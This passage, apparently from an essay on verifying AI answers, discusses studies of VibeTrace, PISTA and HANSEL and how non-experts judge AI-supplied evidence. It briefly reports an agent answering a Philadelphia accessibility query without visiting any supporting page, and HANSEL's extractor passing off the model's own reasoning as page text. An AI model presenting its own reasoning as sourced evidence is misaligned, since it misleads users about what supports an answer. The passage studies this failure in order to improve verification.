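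Giving people more of the AI's own account of its work has mostly changed how they feel. PISTA did show the underlying formulas, which people could have checked themselves, but only six of the 16 participants used that feature. Showing arguments for and against an answer gives readers a second view, but the AI supplies both sides and readers have to know enough to choose between them.

None of this helps a reader much if they can't judge the subject. The people who tested VibeTrace had used coding agents, those who tested PISTA had used Excel, and HANSEL's tasks required little more than everyday experience of shopping and travel websites. Warren and colleagues recruited non-experts, but they selected the documents and told participants that all of them were reasonably reliable. They withheld the sources' names, and some participants looked for other signs of quality, such as whether a document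 contained statistics. A link can take such a reader to the evidence without helping them weigh it. Even physicians struggled when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, and someone who has never heard of a mock client won't recognise the warning in Yang and colleagues' example.

Missing evidence is easier for a non-expert to notice because it leaves an empty space. One agent, asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from the model's training without visiting a page that supported the answer. HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer.

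This only works if the software leaves the space empty. HANSEL uses a language model to choose the evidence. Two people checked the 532 passages it extracted and judged 86 invalid. Some of these contained the model's own reasoning instead of text from the page.
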